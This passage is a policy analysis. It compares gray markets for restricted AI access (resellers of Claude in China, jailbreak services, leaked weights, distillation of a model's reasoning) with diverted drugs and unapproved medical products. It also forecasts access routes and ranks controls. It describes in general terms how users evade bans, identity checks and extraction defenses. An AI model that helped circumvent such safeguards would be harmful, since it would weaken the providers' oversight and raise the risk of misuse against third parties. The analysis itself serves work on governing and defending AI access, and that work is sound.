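Clinics selling unapproved stem-cell treatments have claimed a legal exemption for much longer. They commonly advertise treatments for arthritis, back pain and nerve diseases, for which FDA has approved no stem-cell product. In one common procedure, a clinic removes a patient's fat, extracts a mixture of cells from it and injects the cells back into the patient. FDA's rules exempt some uses of a patient's own tissue, including tissue that a surgeon removes and returns in the same operation. Clinics argued that this exemption covered them, while FDA held that processing the fat created a drug that needed approval.

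Turner and Knoepfler (2016) searched online for American businesses that advertised stem-cell treatments directly to patients and found 351, with 570 clinics. Turner (2021) found 1,480 businesses with 2,754 clinics, about four times as many businesses and nearly five times as many clinics. Some of the increase may come from better searching, but it is large enough to leave little doubt that the industry grew quickly. Neither count shows how many patients the clinics treated.

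For most of that period, FDA had a stated policy of holding back on enforcement. In November 2017 it clarified which treatments needed approval but gave businesses three years to comply, as long as their products didn't raise safety concerns. It then extended this grace period to the end of May 2021 because of the pandemic. In the meantime it warned some clinics and sent milder letters to hundreds of businesses and doctors. The industry was already growing before 2017, and without a comparison country or state it is impossible to tell how much the grace period added to that growth.

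Court cases took even longer. In 2015 three women suffered severe vision loss after a Florida clinic injected cells from their fat into their eyes. The FDA sued the company in 2018, a court ordered it to stop in 2019, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2021. The FDA also sued a group of California clinics in 2018, but a judge ruled in 2022 that their cell mixture was not a drug. Clinics elsewhere could cite that ruling for two years, until the federal appeals court for the western states reversed it in September 2024 and held that the surgical exemption didn't apply.

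Some states have since begun to allow unapproved treatments. Since July 2025, Florida has let doctors offer certain unapproved stem-cell treatments for orthopedic problems, wounds and pain if they tell patients that FDA has not approved them and use cells from facilities that meet the law's standards. Montana passed a broader law in 2025 that lets licensed centers sell experimental treatments that have completed the first phase of human testing. These laws don't override federal law, so a Florida doctor can follow the state's rules and still violate FDA's. But because the state licenses doctors, its permission removes one of the main threats to their business.

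### Price, legal ambiguity and slow enforcement

High prices explain much of the demand for copied weight-loss drugs. Buying semaglutide lawfully would have cost people several times as much as buying a copy. Price explains little of the demand for stem-cell treatments, which often cost thousands of dollars and generally aren't covered by insurance. Patients pay because no approved version exists, which is also why people buy retatrutide. A manufacturer can win back people who buy copies of its drug by cutting its price, but patients who want an unapproved treatment will respond only to approval, a good alternative or evidence that the treatment doesn't work.

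In both cases, legal ambiguity made buying easier. People who buy from a dealer or a Claude reseller have to find one and may worry about being caught. A patient who sees a clinic's advertisement, talks to a licensed doctor and pays by credit card has neither problem, and may assume that someone has checked the product. The shortage also made copied drugs legal for a time, and companies used that time to build supply chains, find customers and learn to advertise. They still had all of this when the permission ended, though they no longer had a clear right to sell.

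Slow enforcement then gave these businesses time to gain political support. Hims & Hers met White House reviewers five days before HHS released its peptide policy, although consumer advocates got a meeting too. The Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding and an association of independent pharmacists oppose a bill in Congress that would generally limit a pharmacy to 20 copies of a commercial drug a month. Florida's law came after stem-cell clinics had operated openly in the state for years. Earlier enforcement might not have succeeded, but it would have faced fewer businesses and patients with something to lose. Hims & Hers gave up its $49 pill before the pill had an established market, although the company may have worried more about Novo's lawyers than about FDA.

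## What the cases share, where AI differs, and which controls carry over

Restrictions on four AI products and five groups of medical products led to very different trades.

| Restricted product | Who wanted it | How they got it | Control that did most | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in China | Mostly developers, academics and students | Resellers, some of whom sell fakes | None has visibly reduced ordinary resale | A trade in borrowed identities and users' conversations |
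| Claude Mythos | Security testers, biologists, foreign researchers | A contractor's access; rival models | Keeping the model on computers where Anthropic can end access | Small firms and foreign researchers wait or go without |
| Forbidden answers from AI models | Criminals, makers of sexual images, the curious | Jailbreak services, stolen accounts, free chatbots | Probably stronger safeguards on the newest models | Perhaps a move to models on private computers |
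| Model weights | Rival developers, hobbyists, attackers | Distillation, a few leaks, lawful open-weight models | Defenses against distillation | Extra work for some honest developers |
| Prescription opioids | Dependent users, patients in pain | Friends, lax clinics, then heroin and fentanyl | Closing Florida's pill mills, for about two years | More deaths from heroin and fentanyl |
| Methamphetamine ingredients | Illegal drug makers | Exempt cold medicines, then foreign producers | Action against bulk suppliers in 1995 | Trouble and expense for people with colds |
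| Methadone and buprenorphine | Mostly people avoiding withdrawal | Patients' spare doses | Watching patients swallow methadone | Frequent visits that some patients can't manage |
| Sodium oxybate and fast-acting fentanyl | Few outsiders (oxybate); patients without cancer (fentanyl) | Hardly any known diversion (oxybate); enrolled doctors (fentanyl) | One pharmacy with one record | Delays and less competition |
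| Weight-loss drugs, peptides and stem cells | People who couldn't pay full price or had no approved treatment | Compounded copies, research powders, clinics | Probably lower official prices | Wrong doses and contaminated vials |

The evidence for the "control that did most" is stronger in some cases than in others. Researchers followed supervised methadone in two countries for about 15 years, while the distillation estimate comes from Anthropic and covers a few months.

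### What predicted the outcome

Five features of these markets seem to explain most of the differences between the nine cases. These explanations are only informed guesses, because nine cases are too few to properly test five explanations, especially ones chosen with the outcomes already known.

The size of a trade depends most on the share of its buyers who have an ordinary need. Programmers in Beijing, people in withdrawal and people trying to lose weight want roughly what lawful customers want, and the trades that serve them are large and often fairly open. WormGPT was useful mainly to criminals, and its known income was under $30,000. Dangerous buyers also hide among ordinary ones. Giving ordinary buyers a lawful alternative should therefore shrink the trade and make the remaining buyers easier to spot.

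Whether a restriction does good depends largely on the closest substitute. For many OxyContin users that was heroin, but for Czech heroin users it was buprenorphine, which is safer. For most people an AI company turns away, the closest substitute is a lawful open-weight model, and their use of it is usually harmless.

A large price gap attracts people to the gray market who could have bought the official product, as happened with cheap copies of semaglutide. The gap matters less where no lawful product exists. Some buyers of retatrutide, or of Claude in China, would still look for a seller if the discount disappeared.

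The number of supply points is the best guide to how long a control will last. A single pharmacy can track every bottle of sodium oxybate, but Czech patients could get buprenorphine from any doctor. Resellers of AI access are also scattered. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 sellers they studied used open-source software to pool and redistribute access, so newcomers don't have to build their own. But having few supply points isn't enough if nobody enforces the control there. Fast-acting fentanyl came from a handful of manufacturers, and they removed no doctors for prescribing it to patients without opioid tolerance.

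Buyers' ability to detect fakes affects whom a trade can serve. Reviews helped darknet customers trust sellers they had never met, while people who tried to buy jailbreak services often got nothing. A trade can survive without buyers' trust if its prices are low enough, as the resale of Claude has, but it will suit a hobbyist better than someone who needs reliable medical answers.

Fakes and altered models can also be less safe. Zhang and colleagues rated how harmful the models' answers were. Some resold versions scored nearly twice as high as the official one, while others scored below it. A buyer may therefore get weaker safeguards without looking for a jailbreak.

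### How buyers will get the next restricted model

These features suggest how people will get a frontier model that a company withholds from them. The percentages below are rough judgments, and the forecasts run to the end of 2027.

| Route | Forecast | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | Resellers in China will still openly advertise Anthropic's newest public model | 95% |
| Resale | Their usual price will still be under half the official price | 65% |
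| Resale | No lasting public market will develop in models that only vetted users may use | 75% |
| Jailbreak services | No service will provide reliable access to a leading closed model's most heavily guarded abilities for three months | 70% |
| Leaked weights | Nobody will publish the weights of a leading closed model without its maker's permission | 93% |
| Open-weight substitutes | One will match Claude Fable 5.2's December 2026 score on Artificial Analysis's index | 90% |
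| Open-weight substitutes | They will serve more refused users than all the unauthorized routes together | 70% |

Resale will probably survive because most buyers have ordinary needs, the discount is large and the suppliers are scattered. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) relays reports that large companies such as Ant Group and ByteDance also got around Anthropic's rules, using overseas entities and cloud services.

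In its filing to go public, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth*, 2026). The estimate covers every kind of violation, not only resale. Anthropic stepped up enforcement in August and September and expects the share to fall, but warns that some of these customers may return through new accounts. Resellers' prices are harder to predict than their survival, because faster bans and metered pricing would both raise their break-even price.

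A model for vetted users has a smaller market. Few ordinary users need it, the company knows which organizations it has approved, and an organization that lends out its access could lose that access. Someone may well share a login with friends, as seems to have happened with Mythos Preview, but a seller who advertised one would invite an investigation.

Few people with an ordinary need buy jailbreak services, which have a reputation for fraud and compete with open-weight models that are free to download. These services will probably continue as a small trade aimed at beginners. The probability of this forecast is only 70% because a single new jailbreak that worked reliably could supply many sellers at once.

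The known leaks of weights involved models that a company had shared with outsiders. The leading US companies don't share the weights of their best models that way. These cases give little basis for estimating how likely a government is to steal weights secretly.

Open-weight models are legal, cheap and only months behind frontier models. After the June export order, Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might move to models from their own countries, but noted that Europe had no strong alternative. Europeans who lost access to American models might therefore turn to Chinese ones. This last forecast is less certain, and would be hard to check, because nobody counts refused users.

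### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A diverted pill serves one person once. If patients divert 1% of a drug, the illicit market gets only 1% of production, whereas one copied model file can supply everyone who wants it. Resold access to a hosted model is more like the pill, because each request uses the provider's computers and the reseller has to keep paying for access or stealing it. A model's answers are in between, since someone has to obtain them once but can then copy them freely. Qian (2026) found several datasets of unclear origin on Hugging Face that contained Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning.

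The provider of a hosted model can refuse any request, whereas nobody can stop a pill from being used once it leaves the pharmacy. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) similarly points out that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, but nobody can take back a chip after it is exported. Resale weakens the provider's control by hiding the user's identity. Qian argues that resale also makes coordinated misuse harder to detect with tools such as Anthropic's Clio, which looks for patterns across conversations.

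AI capabilities also become cheap much faster than drugs do. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes controlling the frontier from controlling a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack the power grid. Training the best model costs more each year, so a government has only a few companies to watch, but a fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reproduce. If nuclear weapons worked the same way, a bomb would need less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because the traces in its soil would be enough.

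Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose keeping dangerous AI away from malicious people by tracking chips, protecting weights and building in safeguards. In response, Toner says she thinks that doing this indefinitely would be ineffective and would threaten freedom. She favors a limited delay, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to give society time to build defenses. They disagree less about the next year or two, since she accepts that all three measures may have a place. She also concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly.

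The harm from AI may also fall on people other than the buyer. An overdose kills the person who took the drug, so deaths rise roughly with the number of users. Most buyers of resold access to Claude harm nobody, but a single buyer might harm thousands of strangers. The number of buyers is therefore a much worse measure of danger for AI than for drugs.

The drug cases are probably too pessimistic in one respect. A programmer who loses access to Claude can switch to Kimi and doesn't go into withdrawal the way a dependent opioid user does. The share of opioid users who moved to something more dangerous is therefore a poor predictor of what AI users will do when refused access.

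### Why stopping 95% may not be enough

Suppose 10,000 people use a diverted drug and each has a 1-in-200 chance of dying from it in a year, for an expected 50 deaths. A control that stops 95% of the diversion leaves 500 users and 2.5 expected deaths. Even if a fifth of the other 9,500 switched to a drug twice as deadly, they would add only 19 deaths. The total would be 21.5, less than half the original 50.

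Suppose 10,000 people have diverted access to an AI model, and 20 of them want to use it for an attack that would kill 100,000 people. Suppose also that each of the 20 has a 2% chance of succeeding in a given year.

| Invented yearly figures | No control | Control stops 95% of all users, including attackers | Control stops 95% of all users but only half of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with diverted access | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |
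| Attackers among them | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one successful attack | 33% | 2% | 18% |
| Expected deaths | 40,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

If the control stops attackers as often as everyone else, expected deaths fall by 95%, the same as the drop in drug users. But few people would call a 2% yearly chance of such an attack a success. The control is also likely to stop a smaller share of attackers than of ordinary users. As Sytsma notes, raising the cost of a capability changes the decision for people who are close to undecided, and a committed attacker probably isn't. Attackers can also try again, and someone with a 5% chance of getting past a check on each attempt is more likely than not to succeed within 14 independent attempts.

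To reduce the yearly risk to 1 in 1,000, a control would have to stop 99.75% of the attackers. Two barriers that each stopped 95% would be enough if their failures were unrelated. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends layers of this kind for Google DeepMind, including training models to refuse, monitoring, vetted access and security for the weights. But one failure can defeat several layers. A thief who takes over an approved user's account gets past both the identity check and the vetting, and one who copies the weights also escapes the monitoring. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that, although tests can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, more research is needed to relate this to overall risk.

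In this example, a control that stops only half of the attackers still prevents 20,000 expected deaths a year. The true number of would-be attackers and their chances of success are unknown. The example shows only that even a large, properly measured fall in resale would not establish that the catastrophic risk had fallen as much.

### Ranking the controls

For AI, the evidence supports ranking the controls roughly in the following order. This order gives weight to both ordinary resale and catastrophic misuse, so someone concerned with only one would rank them differently.

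| Control | Against ordinary resale | Against rare catastrophic misuse | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use under supervision | Moderate | Strong for hosted models, none for downloaded ones | Low to moderate |
| 2. Controls on what turns a capability into harm | None | Potentially strong, especially in biology | Low for most people |
| 3. Lawful access and pricing | Strong where companies are willing to sell | Indirect | Usually a benefit |
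| 4. Central records that someone acts on | Moderate | Moderate | Loss of privacy, errors that spread |
| 5. Pressure on concentrated suppliers | Strong but often temporary | Moderate | Low if narrow |
| 6. Limits on quantity | Moderate, mainly against distillation | Weak | Moderate for heavy users |
| 7. Identity checks | Weak alone | Weak alone | High for people without the right documents |
| 8. Takedowns | Weak unless very fast | Weak | Moderate |
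| 9. Prosecution | Weak across borders | Weak | Low |

### Supervision and lawful access

Supervision ranks first because it applies to each use, whoever the user is. Methadone deaths per dose fell sharply when British pharmacists began watching patients swallow it, and buprenorphine injections leave patients with nothing to sell. The AI equivalent is a hosted model whose provider screens requests and limits what users can take away.

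Anthropic has recently used this approach against distillation. The companies that copy Claude most want the reasoning it writes before it answers. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic found that a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Anthropic now restricts access to the reasoning of its newer models and blocks attempts to extract it. Anthropic (2026) estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that these methods have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%.

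That is the largest reduction anyone has reported for an AI access control in these cases. But it is the company's own early estimate, and it measures how much data was collected, not how good the resulting models are. The score of 71.8% suggests that a rival can still learn a lot from summaries.

The defenses cause some trouble for honest customers. Some developers have to update their software. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, which could still mean up to a million mistakes per billion legitimate requests. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so a customer may pay for a harmless request that was blocked.

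Lawful access is the best way to reduce ordinary demand. Lower official prices probably drew some patients back from compounded weight-loss drugs. But wider access can create new suppliers, as it apparently did with opioid treatment in Sweden. An AI company can control this better because it can monitor what a new customer does with an account.

In AI, lawful access could mean a public model with strong safeguards, a quick review for biologists and security testers, or subsidized accounts for small organizations. The main obstacle to offering it is that some restrictions, such as Anthropic's ban on sales in China, are meant to keep certain customers out. Ending flat-rate subscriptions would remove a cheap source of access for resellers but make Claude more expensive for honest heavy users.

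### Records, suppliers and quantity limits

A central record helps only if someone has to check it and has a reason to act. Prescription databases reduced doctor shopping only where states made doctors check them. AI companies already keep detailed records of their own customers, but a customer banned by one company can go to another, much as patients crossed state lines. Anthropic has urged other developers and platforms to build similar defenses against distillation, according to 许, because otherwise distillers can move to a less protected model. A shared list of organizations that AI companies had caught reselling access or copying models would make it harder for them to switch companies.

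AI companies also lose money when they act on their records. The makers of fast-acting fentanyl had a similar conflict of interest. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. That is encouraging, but an independent audit of its records would be better evidence than the company's word. A shared list could also harm legitimate users. Companies would have to exchange information about their customers, and one mistaken entry could shut someone out of every major model.

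Action against concentrated suppliers had a more dramatic effect than any other medical control. It caused the methamphetamine shortage of 1995, but the shortage did not last. Account merchants and resellers are too scattered for such an operation. Better targets would be the cloud companies from which shell companies buy access, and large Chinese firms that do business in the United States.

The developers of the leading open-weight models are another concentrated group, but cutting training material, as Moonshot did, would achieve little unless nearly all of them did it. Narrow action of this kind has little effect on legitimate users. The June export order was broad in practice because it led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 for everyone.

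Quantity limits work best when the harmful use requires a lot of the product. Limits on cold medicine hindered home laboratories but did not reduce methamphetamine use. Training a frontier model requires a lot of computing power, and Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies verify customers who use more than a set amount, keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the government. The threshold could spare most users these checks, but the government would have to revise it as training became more efficient.

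Usage limits on individual accounts are less useful against distillation than they seem. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges each. An honest programmer could have that many, so a limit low enough to stop the copying would also affect ordinary customers. The company's newer approach tightens limits only for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, which is fairer but depends on detecting the attempts. Usage limits also do very little against an attacker who needs only a few dangerous answers.

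### Identity checks, takedowns and prosecution

Identity checks alone are weak. Buyers of pseudoephedrine got around them by pooling legal purchases, and Qian argues that each new check by AI companies has similarly created business for people who know how to get around it. She also points out that this can harm people who never use AI, because someone who collects a person's facial data to pass an identity check can later use it to open a fraudulent bank account.

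The checks are more useful when combined with other controls. A ban has little effect on someone who can open another account in minutes, so a check that makes new accounts harder to get makes every ban more effective. Checks on organizations may also work better than checks on individuals, because a company's owners, business records and history are harder to replace than an ID card. The main drawback of the checks is the burden on legitimate users who lack the right documents or don't want to give a company their photograph.

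Takedowns have a poor record against online drug markets, though the Hansa operation was a partial exception. AI companies close accounts on a much larger scale. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), after reporting 1.45 million for the previous six months. These figures cover all kinds of violations, and the nearly eightfold rise could reflect better detection, more abuse or both.

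The speed of bans matters more than their number, because a reseller profits only if an account lasts long enough to cover its cost. 许 reports that Anthropic closed some distillers' accounts less than two hours after an attack began. At that speed, even accounts opened with stolen cards could become unprofitable, but it isn't clear how many bans are that fast.

Faster bans also leave less time to check for mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals. The reversals were less than 0.4% of all bans, but some people who wrongly lost their accounts probably never appealed.

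Prosecution ranks last mainly because so many sellers are abroad. All four defendants Microsoft named, for example, lived outside the United States. Legal action is more promising against card thieves in countries that cooperate, or against companies with American assets to lose. Prosecuting ordinary buyers would achieve less. Zhang and colleagues don't treat a researcher's use of a reseller as misconduct in itself, because official access can be unaffordable or unavailable.

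### Controls on what turns a capability into harm

An attacker with a capable model still needs other things to cause harm, and controls on those things work even if the model is freely available. If such controls reduced each attacker's yearly chance of success in the invented example from 2% to 0.2%, ten attackers with access would pose a combined risk of about 2% a year instead of 18%.

In biology, Toner's suggestions include screening access to key materials such as synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. She offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in the field. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report that sets out nine strategies for guarding against a range of people who could use AI to design and release a biological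 weapon.

The closest medical evidence comes from methamphetamine, and it is discouraging for controls on materials because makers of the drug repeatedly found new ingredients or suppliers. But their profits could pay for experiments and cover the losses from failures. Someone planning a single attack has no such income, and each attempt to buy a suspicious material risks exposure. Controls on materials may therefore work better against a small group of terrorists than they did against drug makers, though probably not against a government. The controls would also impose checks and delays on legitimate laboratories.

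Hackers need few physical materials, so in cybersecurity the equivalent is to make targets harder to attack. Shah and colleagues recommend using AI to patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure quickly, and Toner suggests helping its operators improve their security and planning for recovery after a major attack. Patched systems also resist attackers who don't use AI. But a patch protects people only once it reaches them, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox exploited that delay.
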